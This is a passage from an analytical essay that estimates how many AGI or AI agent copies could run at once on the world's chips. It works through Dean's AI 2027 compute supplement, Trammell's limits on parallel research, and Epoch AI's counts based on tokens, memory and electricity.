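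### More chips than the training cluster

Even with these corrections, the estimates are based on the chips in one training cluster, which Byrnes argues is usually the wrong stock to count. A company whose AGI could do any remote job could turn computing power into revenue, so it could outbid other customers for cloud servers and use the profits to rent more. If two companies had AGI, they would bid against each other, but the cloud provider's chips would end up running AGIs whoever won. Chips would also end up running AGIs if the weights were stolen or leaked. To estimate how many AGIs could run, Byrnes would therefore divide most of the world's computing power, including home PCs, by the amount one AGI needs.

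Karnofsky also expects the first copies to earn money for more hardware, which could quickly raise their number into the billions. Steinhardt is more cautious and allows for perhaps ten times as many copies as the training cluster could hold. He estimates that training GPT-4 took about 0.01% of the world's computing resources, but he expects later training runs to take a larger share, leaving less to rent.

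*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized* estimates the minimum amount of text that human-level AI could process per second. It assumes that the world would devote at least a quarter of its AI chips, or 10²¹ FLOP/s when it was written, to running such AI. A small training run leaves most of those chips free and produces a model that needs little compute to run. A run that uses all of them for a year produces the most compute-intensive model they can train, but by the post's calculation the chips could still process about 23 million tokens a second with it. That is roughly 500,000 streams of text at 50 tokens a second each.

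Renting cloud servers takes time, because other customers hold contracts for them and the AGI company would not have the revenue to outbid everyone until its own customers decided to buy. A government worried about theft might also forbid the company to use outside machines. Byrnes accepts that AGI could run only on its developer's hardware for a period, but doubts that events in those months would do much to change what follows. The estimate based on the training cluster is most useful for that period.

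Even then, the developer may not want to fill the cluster with copies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that a company needs its training chips for the next model. Its "extremely rough" guess is that 60% of a lab's computing power goes to customers, 30% to training and 10% to experiments. AI researchers would compete for computing power with the experiments, which already limit the pace of research. Inference Magazine argues that the lab should run no AI researchers if their ideas were no better than those of the best human researchers. This goes too far, because copies could also write code, check results and make better use of the experiments the lab can run. But the objection is a good reason not to assume that a lab would devote a whole training cluster to automated research.

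### Compute overhang

If 580,000 copies, or even 50,000, can start work when training ends, the compute overhang is large. Most new machines spread only as fast as factories can build them, but the number of AGIs could go from zero to hundreds of thousands in the time it takes to load the weights, before companies or governments have seen how a few of them behave. The copies might then improve the software that runs them, so that the same chips could run more copies.

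Devrandom thinks a million AGIs might amount to a superintelligence by dividing up tasks as a human organisation does. Because the copies would have identical weights, anything one learned through further training could go to all the others at once. One reader objected that a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 did not add up to a much smarter model. Another thought identical copies might share blind spots, and a third asked why a million more workers would transform a world that already has eight billion people. Devrandom replied that the AGIs could concentrate on AI research, while most people are busy keeping civilisation going. The AGIs would still have to wait for experiments, as Inference Magazine says, so their number alone doesn't determine how much faster research would go.

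The overhang could even make the arrival of AGI more gradual. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized* argues that, with tens of millions of tokens a second available, AI systems could contribute more to research than people do while each token was worth much less than a second of a researcher's thought. They would make up the difference by thinking for longer, splitting up problems and generating many possible solutions. People would then see many weaker systems at work before any single one matched a human expert, and could follow most of their individual steps. The argument depends on more thinking and more attempts making up for a lack of ability. The post acknowledges that if they can't, human researchers would stay ahead until the models suddenly became good enough to overtake them by a huge margin.

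Another reason to expect a smaller overhang is that frontier systems use more and more computation for each task. Longer reasoning shrinks the overhang, but a larger model doesn't do so by itself, because the cluster that trains it is larger too. If the first AGI reached human level only by writing 100 times as many tokens as the example allows, the 580,000 copies would do the work of 5,800 people. In a 2023 report, Davidson considered a similar case, where the first AGI workforce is smaller than the human one because each AI worker takes so much computing power to run. Such a system might at first cost more than the people it could replace, which would give researchers and governments time to study it before it spread.

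How long a cost handicap would last depends on how fast the cost falls. At the 13-fold annual decline that Emberson and Roodman measured, a hundredfold handicap would disappear in under two years, though their benchmarks may not represent long tasks. AGIs that worked on their own efficiency might remove it sooner.

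## A scenario calculation: the research agents of AI 2027

Most estimates based on the training cluster assume that the developer fills it with copies of the model. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the fictional leading company uses only 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) calculates how many agents this 6% could run and at what speed. He gives the size of the model, the memory and bandwidth of the chip and the length of each agent's context, so readers can redo the arithmetic.

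### The budget, the model and the chip

Dean starts with the world's supply of chips. He expects the average chip to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and production to grow 1.65-fold, limited by the supply of HBM and by advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors. The world's computing power therefore grows about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The leading company's share rises from about 5% to between 15% and 20%. The company averages 7 million H100e in the first quarter of 2027 and 15 million in the last, so 6% of its computing power is about 400,000 H100e at the start of the year and roughly a million by the end. Dean calls the forecast of the world's supply informed, but the division of computing power within the company only a best guess.

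To estimate the model's size, he assumes a training run 1,000 times as large as GPT-4's and applies the square-root rule to GPT-4o, which he thinks has 200 billion active parameters. This gives 6.3 trillion parameters, which he rounds up to 10 trillion. At 4 bits each, they take up 5 terabytes. The 10 trillion figure is "dense-equivalent", meaning that the model costs as much to run as a dense model of that size. One of his examples is a mixture of experts with 20 trillion parameters, of which 2.5 trillion are active.

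Dean also forecasts the chip, which he expects the company to design specifically for running models, with AI doing much of the design work. It would have 60 times the area of an H100, with HBM stacked directly on top of the processor. Each chip would count as 100 H100e and have 17.8 terabytes of memory and 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

One of his footnotes lists the chip's memory as 360 stacks of 24 gigabytes each, or only 8.6 terabytes in total. The 24 is probably a mistake, because Dean's figures for a future Nvidia chip imply 4 gigabytes per layer of a stack. A 12-layer stack would then hold 48 gigabytes, and 360 stacks would hold 17.3 terabytes. With 8.6 terabytes, the chip would have room for about 70 agents instead of the 440 he calculates.

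### From 1,000 chips to 300,000 agents

Dean calculates two extremes for 1,000 of these chips. To run as many agents as possible, the company loads a full set of weights on every chip. After 5 terabytes for weights and 1.8 for other purposes, each chip has 11 terabytes left for contexts, enough for 440 agents at 25 gigabytes each. The chip must read all 16 terabytes of weights and contexts to write one token for every agent, so each agent writes 45 tokens a second. To run agents as fast as possible, the company spreads each set of weights over ten chips and runs only ten agents on them. The ten chips read 5.3 terabytes to write one token for every agent, at a combined 7,200 terabytes a second, so each agent writes about 1,350 tokens a second.

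For early 2027, Dean chooses a point between the extremes, with 300,000 agents running at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 chips. He doesn't say how the company would arrange the chips, but groups of four chips with 300 agents each reproduce both figures. To generate one token for each of its agents, a group would read 5 terabytes of weights and 7.5 terabytes of contexts. At 2,880 terabytes a second, it could do this 230 times a second. With the same total number of agents, groups of three chips would give 203 tokens a second and groups of five would give 250. This arrangement is a reconstruction, and since Dean describes his figures as averages, the company could also mix faster and slower groups.

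| Arrangement of 1,000 chips | Agents per set of weights | Data read per step | Total agents | Tokens per second each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip per instance | 440 | 16 TB | 440,000 | 45 |
| Four chips per instance (reconstruction) | 300 | 12.5 TB | 75,000 | 230 |
| Ten chips per instance | 10 | 5.3 TB | 1,000 | 1,350 |

The middle arrangement uses less than a fifth of the memory. The company could fit far more agents on the chips, but they would all run more slowly.

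### Memory for each agent

The 25 gigabytes per agent depend on the model's design. Dean assumes a context of 20,000 tokens, 250 layers, and a width of 50,000, so each token is represented by a list of 50,000 numbers as it passes through the layers. Ordinary attention stores two such lists, a key and a value, for each token in every layer. At half a byte per number, this comes to 250 gigabytes per agent, and only 44 agents would fit on a chip.

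Dean gets from 250 gigabytes to 25 by assuming grouped-query attention. Each layer has many attention heads, which search the context for different things. In the original design, each head stores its own keys and values, but in grouped-query attention, several heads share one set. A tenfold reduction is reasonable, since Llama 3.1 405B has 16 heads sharing each set. DeepSeek-V3 saves more memory by storing a single short, compressed list per token in each layer. With 250 layers instead of that model's 61, this format would need about 5 gigabytes for 20,000 tokens.

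The context length is less realistic. The median request in SemiAnalysis' recordings of coding agents had 142,000 tokens of input. Storing that much context would take 178 gigabytes per agent in Dean's design, so a chip would have room for 62 agents. In DeepSeek's format it would take about 35 gigabytes, and a chip would have room for about 315. Dean's short contexts and bulky storage format therefore nearly offset each other in their effect on the number of agents per chip.

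Longer contexts would also slow the agents. In Dean's design, the groups of four chips could still hold 300 contexts of 142,000 tokens in memory, but the speed would fall from 230 tokens a second to 49. With DeepSeek's format, it would fall only to about 185.

### Arithmetic and communication

Dean bases the speeds on memory bandwidth alone, but the chips must also finish the arithmetic for each step. With a dense model of 10 trillion parameters, 300,000 agents at 230 tokens a second need 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second. The 4,000 chips can do at most 8 × 10²⁰ with 8-bit numbers, which would limit each agent to about 130 tokens a second. Arithmetic on 4-bit numbers might run twice as fast, but the chips would still have to work at almost 90% of their peak to reach 230 tokens a second, far above the 5% to 30% that Denain and colleagues assume for OpenAI.

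A mixture of experts with 2.5 trillion active parameters avoids this problem, because the arithmetic falls to 43% of the 8-bit peak. But its 20 trillion total parameters take up 10 terabytes instead of 5, and the chips have to read them all because a batch of 300 uses nearly every expert. Each agent would then write 165 tokens a second.

Communication between chips matters most at the fast extreme. Dean assumes that the links between chips are fast enough not to slow the model down, and he is "relatively confident" that a fuller treatment wouldn't change his results much. But with 250 layers and two exchanges per layer, each token needs 500 exchanges. At the 2.37 microseconds that Shen and colleagues measured for small messages, these take 1.2 milliseconds, while reading the memory takes 0.7 milliseconds. The speed would fall from 1,350 tokens a second to about 520, and in the middle arrangement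 from 230 to about 180. To come close to 1,350, the company would need much faster links than those in current Nvidia racks.

### The figures for late 2027

Dean's summary gives about 1 million agents at 500 words a second for the end of 2027, while his detailed table gives 600,000 at 430 tokens, or roughly 320 words, a second. The total output in the summary is about 2.6 times as large. Dean expects better algorithms to have shrunk the model to 2 trillion parameters by then. The table is the safer source because, at that model size, its figures would require about half of the chips' peak 8-bit throughput, while the summary's would exceed the peak.

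Dean equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking speed, and 230 tokens a second with about 20 times. This conversion is optimistic compared with METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 needs 28 to 280 tokens a second to match a person's speed. By that measure, agents generating 230 tokens a second would work at 0.8 to 8 times a person's speed, and 300,000 of them would do the work of 250,000 to 2.5 million people, rather than the 6 million implied by Dean's figure of 20 times.

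### How the inputs compare with events

The world's stock of chips at the end of 2025 was close to Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then and that about 16 million were running, assuming chips enter use three months after sale. Dean's forecast of 40 million for the end of 2026 now looks about right or somewhat low, since Li found that the world's capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

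Growth may be slower after that. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, predicts that the machines that print the most advanced chips will become a bottleneck and that growth in data-centre power will fall from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031. It reports that forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project also predicts slower growth than the 2025 forecast did.

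The leading company's computing power is also on course. Dean uses OpenAI as his example and assumes an average of 4 million H100e in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cites imply roughly fourfold growth in 2026, to about 7 million, which would match Dean's figure for early 2027. But OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, more than the $30 billion and $40 billion in Dean's tables.

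The scenario's publisher, AI Futures Project, similarly found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Its best guess, though it was very unsure, was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Dean had expected a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times the size of the one before it, to finish by February 2026.

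A smaller training run would probably mean a smaller model than Dean assumes. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. If contexts took up the same space as before, the groups of four chips could then run their 300 agents at about 320 tokens a second instead of 230.

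The in-house chip is the least certain input. In Epoch AI's sales records, which run to late 2025, the most powerful chips are rated at about 2.5 H100e each, a fortieth of Dean's forecast. Dean also lists a wafer-sized Cerebras chip, which has 21,000 terabytes a second of bandwidth but only 44 gigabytes of memory, so storing his model's weights alone would take 114 of them.

The forecast chip has about the same memory and bandwidth as a whole GB300 NVL72 rack, which has 20.7 terabytes and 576 terabytes a second. The rack has much more arithmetic capacity, about 180 H100e, so a given H100e total amounts to fewer racks than in-house chips. In early 2027, 400,000 H100e would be about 2,200 racks. If the 300,000 agents were spread over these racks, each would write nearly 70 tokens a second before any delays. Even an agent with a rack to itself couldn't exceed 115 tokens a second, because the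 chips take almost 9 milliseconds to read the weights for each token. The company could therefore run Dean's number of agents without the new chip, but at less than a third of the speed he gives.

The agents are further behind the scenario's schedule than the hardware is. The AI Futures Project estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that the speed-up AI gives to software research was behind schedule. At that pace, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. If chips keep arriving roughly on time, a company that reaches this stage late will have more of them than Dean assumed.

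### More agents or faster ones

Dean says he "naively" assumes a roughly even preference for more agents and faster ones. He expects a slight shift towards speed in 2028, as additional agents become less useful and factories begin producing new kinds of hardware.

The best choice depends on how well research divides among many workers. Suppose progress is proportional to the agents' speed, multiplied by the number of agents raised to some power. With a power of 1, doubling the number of agents helps as much as doubling their speed. With a power of 0.7, doubling the number raises progress by 62%, and with a power of 0.1, by only 7%. The table applies this rule to the three arrangements of 1,000 chips, with progress in the middle one set to 1.

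| Power applied to the number of agents | 440,000 agents at 45 tokens a second | 75,000 agents at 230 | 1,000 agents at 1,350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 1 | 3.8 |

The middle arrangement is best for any power between about 0.4 and 0.9, so Dean's even preference is a sensible choice for a company that doesn't know the true value. Communication delays strengthen the case for the middle arrangement, since they slow the fastest agents most.

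Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress uses a similar power for research. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* claimed that increasing the penalty for working in parallel would delay the model's forecast by five years. A commenter found that lowering the power from 0.7 to 0.1 added only two or three years. Human research may also be a poor guide to the right value for AI. When a field grows, the average ability of its researchers may fall, but the thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first. But identical copies are more likely than people to have the same idea or make the same mistake.

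### Experiments need more chips than the agents do

Faster agents still have to wait for experiments. For an agent that thinks at 20 times human speed, a test that takes a day is equivalent to a 20-day wait. Dean therefore gives experiments much more computing power than the agents. The experiments' share rises from 14% of the company's total in early 2027 to 35% at the end of the year. He keeps the agents' share at 6% because a larger one would leave the company with plenty of researchers but too little computing power to test their ideas.

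Even a 35% share for experiments is small relative to how much the agents think. Dean estimates that OpenAI used 10,000 H100s for experiments in 2024, and elsewhere assumes it had 1,000 employees, which works out to ten H100s each. In late 2027, the 600,000 agents have about nine H100e each. But Dean puts human thinking speed at 10 words a second, and by that measure each agent thinks about 32 times as fast as a person. That leaves about a quarter of an H100e for each human-speed stream of thought, less than a thirtieth of the 2024 figure. The agents would have to choose their experiments far more carefully than people do, or learn more from small ones.

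In the scenario, most of the acceleration comes from better agents rather than more of them. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, the number of agents doubles and their speed almost doubles, so together they write about 3.7 times as many tokens. Over the same period, the speed-up in AI research rises from 4-fold to 2,000-fold, because the agents go from being superhuman programmers to superintelligent researchers. The hardware calculation shows only that a company of the expected size could run hundreds of thousands of agents if someone had built them, not that their abilities would improve this much.

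### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that even a power such as 0.7 overstates how much very large numbers of researchers would speed up research. With a fixed power, each doubling of the workforce speeds up research by the same proportion, so a large enough workforce could make progress arbitrarily fast. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

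He proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers and their equipment or "parallelization technology", which covers ways to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's software for teams of agents, which lets one project use more computing power at once. He thinks researchers were usually scarcer in the past, but automation could reverse that.

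In Trammell's account, AI research has two such limits. Some parts of a training run or experiment must wait for earlier parts, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. The agents also have to learn from each other's results, combine what they find and avoid repeating each other's work, since a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds nothing.

The consequences depend on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, the usual models still hold. For example, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that once AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress. If parallelization technology improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, the intelligence explosion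 still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell accepts that AI agents can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately, which could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. They might coordinate even better by exchanging their internal states directly instead of writing to each other, but a training run would take just as long. Trammell also notes that each agent could become a better researcher, and that later models could think more differently from one another than today's do.

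His argument therefore weakens *AI 2027* less than it weakens forecasts that rely mainly on the number of copies. Its strongest implication for Dean's calculation is that the 300,000th agent might add almost nothing, in which case the company should run fewer agents faster, or use some of the agents' chips for experiments. Nobody knows how many agents a company can run before extra ones add so little. To find out, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

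## Counts based on the world's chips, memory and token output

The agents in *AI 2027* belong to a fictional company and run on a chip nobody has built. Epoch AI has counted agents on real hardware in three studies between October 2025 and October 2026. The results range from 7 million digital workers to 1.9 billion agents, but each study covers different chips and defines a worker differently.

### OpenAI's tokens, divided by a working day

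In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which Epoch AI published in October 2025, Denain and colleagues use a simple ratio:

digital workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens needed for an eight-hour day of work

They estimate OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. The first starts from the chips OpenAI used to run models, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, which could do roughly 10²⁵ operations a day after allowing for idle capacity. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that is between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second starts from ChatGPT usage, which was probably about 4 billion messages a day by September 2025. If each message took 4,000 tokens and API customers added another 25%, the total was 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 19 trillion.

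Denain and colleagues find some reassurance in a comparison with Google, whose models processed about 35 trillion tokens a day in July 2025. That comparison is weaker than it looks because Google's published totals very likely include the text its models read as well as the text they write, according to later work by Epoch AI. Reading usually accounts for most of the tokens.

The number of tokens in a day's work is much harder to estimate. The table shows what 19 trillion tokens a day would amount to under different assumptions.

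| What a day's work takes | Tokens per worker | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's software tasks, low end | 800,000 | 24 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's software tasks, high end | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Denain and colleagues estimate a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate varies 33-fold depending on the assumed exchange rate between tokens and human work, which makes that rate the weakest assumption in the study.

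Two other figures in the study don't match the median of 7 million. The abstract gives "tens of millions" of digital workers, and the text gives a result around 500 times a brain-based count of 100,000, although 7 million is only 70 times that count. These two figures are consistent with each other, since 500 times 100,000 is 50 million, so they are probably left over from an earlier, higher estimate. A change in how the two methods are combined could easily explain the difference. Seven million is close to the middle of the METR figures alone, while giving human thinking speed equal weight would produce about 25 million. The 7 million is the figure to use because it is the one with an interval, but the difference between it and 25 million isn't very meaningful.

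The 70-fold gap with the brain-based count shrinks to about 20-fold when both counts assume the same working hours. Each of the 7 million digital workers works eight hours a day, but the chips run for 24, so 2.3 million agents working around the clock could do the same work. The 100,000 agents in the brain-based count already work around the clock. Each of the 2.3 million agents uses around 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is a twentieth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain but well within his range.

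Long contexts would lower the count, because Denain and colleagues consider only the arithmetic needed for each token. They suggest in a note that a better model would track OpenAI's total memory bandwidth, as Dean did for *AI 2027*.

### One open model on every new Nvidia rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) does model memory bandwidth. It estimates how many tokens a second the world could produce if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, enough to fill 48,000 racks of 72 chips. These chips had roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, and about 40% of its memory bandwidth based on the total of 70 million terabytes a second in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

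The number of chips is known fairly well. Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, and Epoch AI checks its sales estimates against that figure.

The calculation for one GB200 rack, with requests of 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, goes like this. Processing the input takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per request. To write the output, the chips must read all 500 gigabytes of weights a thousand times, which takes 868 milliseconds however many requests share the reading. Each request adds half a millisecond for reading its own KV cache and about another half for arithmetic. Since the chips can process one batch's input while they read memory for another's output, a batch of *B* requests takes

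time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5 × *B* (arithmetic) and 869 + 0.5 × *B* (reading memory)

The two are equal at 869 requests, and a larger batch does not increase output. At that batch size the rack produces about 667,000 tokens a second, and a more detailed version of the model gives a slightly lower figure.

Real machines fall short of this. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design. The predictions fit best when it assumed that chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Those assumptions cut the estimate for the rack to 400,000 tokens a second and the world total from 36 billion to 20 billion. But the largest measured run used far fewer than 72 chips, so the figure for a full rack is an extrapolation.

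Every user must get at least 35 tokens a second, roughly what customers of the leading models were getting at the time. Dividing total output by 35 gives the largest number of streams the racks could serve at once:

| Input per request | Output tokens a second, all racks | Streams at 35 tokens a second | Streams per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 165 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
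| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

An input 16 times as long cuts the output 40-fold, because the arithmetic for attention grows faster than the length of the input.

For agents, the result at 128,000 tokens is probably much too low, because the calculation assumes that the chips process the whole input of every request from the start. If 95% of the input came from cache, as Quilici and colleagues found possible for coding agents, the chips would have only 6,400 new tokens to process. The racks have enough memory for this. At roughly 35 kilobytes per token, the amount Kimi K2.6 stores, they could hold about 12 times as many 128,000-token contexts as the 14 million streams in the table. The true number of agents should therefore be several times 14 million, though still far below the figures for short contexts.

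Using a more capable model would lower the count. About nine months after GPT-5 came out, Kimi K2.6 roughly matched it on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, but GPT-5.5 was already 8 points ahead. GPT-5.5 also cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit, while Kimi's maker sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 needs almost four times as much hardware per token, and the 170 million streams with 25,000 tokens of input would fall to about 45 million.

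### Whether demand would leave room for them

The study mainly concludes that demand is outgrowing supply. Epoch AI thinks demand for tokens is growing about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. Li later measured somewhat faster growth in the capacity to serve agents, at 4.6-fold a year, but that is still less than half the growth in demand. If the study is right, there would be no idle chips for the first AGIs, and running them would require outbidding people who already want the tokens.

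Epoch AI looked at heavy users to gauge potential demand. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which works out to about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple let some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily all used it at rates between these two, they would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

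The high end of this demand range is eight times what the racks could supply at 128,000 tokens of input, so a shortage may already exist. The low end is a hundredth of what they could supply at 8,000 tokens, and at the growth rates Epoch AI gives, demand would take a little over four years to catch up with supply. When a shortage begins therefore depends almost entirely on context length.

Evidence from later in 2026 makes the tenfold growth look less certain. Agents on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, used 7.3 trillion tokens a day in August, compared with 1.4 trillion for people, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, which take far less arithmetic than new text but still occupy memory.

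Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that spending on AI tokens by customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, rose 42% in July 2026, then only 1.5% over the next two months combined. Token use kept growing over those two months while prices fell. Falling prices are evidence against a general shortage, but a few months of data from one card company can't rule out a shortage of the largest models, where Epoch AI expects one.

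### Memory as the cap on chips

Estimating the chip count at the end of 2027 requires a forecast of chip production. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging by value, but only about 12% of its most advanced processors. Chipmakers could have produced many more processors, but there would have been no memory to go with them. Micron, which makes HBM, expects memory shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

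*How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, a report by Jason Li that Epoch AI published in October 2026, therefore starts from memory. Li projects how much HBM manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027 and works out how many GB300s it would be enough for. The rest is one multiplication:

agents = GB300-equivalents × agents per GB300

The result is 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, defines an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

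Li and Bye don't give the number of chips, but it can be roughly reconstructed. In Artificial Analysis' test, one GB300 running DeepSeek V4 Pro served 57.5 agents. If Li used that figure or one close to it, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s. With that many chips, the estimate for frontier models would be between one and five agents per chip.

### Why the range is fivefold, and what makes it billions

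The fivefold range probably reflects uncertainty about how much hardware a frontier agent uses more than uncertainty about how much memory factories will ship. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. If the high end of the count simply had five times as many chips running the same kind of agent, revenue would be five times as high there. It is only about twice as high, so an hour of an agent's work must cost at least two and a half times as much at the low end as at the high end.

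Outsiders can't test how many Claude or GPT agents a chip can serve, because the weights are secret, but they can estimate the number from prices. The cost of an agent-hour is one of the report's stated inputs, along with memory supply and serving benchmarks. Dividing what a chip earns per hour by the hourly price of an agent gives the number of agents on the chip. This estimate would be too low, because the price of an agent-hour includes the developer's profit as well as the hardware cost. If half the price were profit, the chip could run twice as many agents as estimated.

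DeepSeek V4 Pro has open weights, so engineers can load it on a machine and count how many agents it can run. The jump from at most 171 million agents to 1.9 billion has several causes. The model needs little compute for its size, since only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters are active, and it stores context compactly. The test conditions may matter as much. Requests in Artificial Analysis' test average about 27,000 tokens of input. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports a median of 88,000 in recordings of real coding sessions with DeepSeek V4, and a tenth of requests exceeded 272,000. A chip could not hold 57 agents with contexts that long.

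Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives nearly 2 billion agents as the upper bound, assuming they use cheap models. The lower estimates are a better guide for an early AGI, which would presumably need at least as much hardware to run as the frontier models of 2026. The MLPerf result for Kimi K3, at one request per GB300, supports the bottom of Li's range, although the software was immature.

### Running nonstop

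Li and Bye count each agent as 4.2 full-time workers, because an agent can work all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40. The 33 to 171 million agents are then equivalent to 140 to 700 million workers, and the 1.9 billion agents to 8 billion. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

This conversion is the weakest part of the study. It holds only if every chip shipped in three years is running agents day and night. Epoch AI notes that shipped chips take time to enter service and that some may never do so. Companies also need chips for training. If they kept 44% for running models, as OpenAI did in 2025, the number of frontier agents would fall to between 15 and 75 million.

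Agents also don't work through the weekend yet, at least for Ramp's customers. If token use were spread evenly over the week, 14% would fall on Sundays. The actual share was 9.8% at the end of 2025 and had dropped to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as for ordinary card payments. Ramp's economists conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours. If that continued, each agent would supply the hours of about one worker instead of 4.2, and Li's hardware would support 33 to 171 million workers. An early AGI might need less supervision, since it could do most of the supervisor's job.

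An agent may also get more or less done in an hour than a person does. Frontier models in the spring of 2026 typically wrote between 30 and 60 tokens a second. An agent that wrote 35 tokens a second and used as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks would work at between an eighth of a person's speed and slightly more than that person's full speed. Running nonstop, it would do the work of between half a full-time employee and five.

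### Checking the hardware against electricity

Electricity supply also limits the number of chips, independently of memory. In the MLPerf test of Kimi K3, 48 GB300s drew 60 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts each. At that rate, 33 million GB300s would need about 41 gigawatts. At the start of 2026, all the AI chips in the world amounted to more than 15 million H100e and needed a little over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

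The supply of power to AI data centres would therefore have to quadruple in two years, which is about what the trend implies. *Compute Forecast* by Europe 2031 gives recent growth as 2.2-fold a year, which would raise the supply from 10 gigawatts to 48 by the end of 2027. Cooling and chips from before 2025 would use some of that. So the electricity check doesn't contradict Li's count, but almost no power would be spare, and a year's delay in building data centres would leave more than half the chips without power.

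Chip sales point to a larger total. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. About 20 million H100e had shipped by the end of 2025, so roughly 14 million of them must have shipped that year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, sales from 2025 through 2027 would total around 135 million H100e, whereas 33 million GB300s are equivalent to only about 83 million.

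The difference has two likely explanations. The memory shortage may slow sales growth, as Li's method assumes. Or later chips may do more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory, which would raise the H100e total without making room for many more contexts.

### Comparing the counts

A March 2026 blog post from outside Epoch AI, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, estimates that the whole world's computing power could support 6.8 million digital employees, about as many as Denain and colleagues found for OpenAI alone. But each of these employees is far more productive, with 10 to 100 times a person's output of code and documents. The post rates agents no faster than people at clicking through ordinary desktop software, partly because they need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

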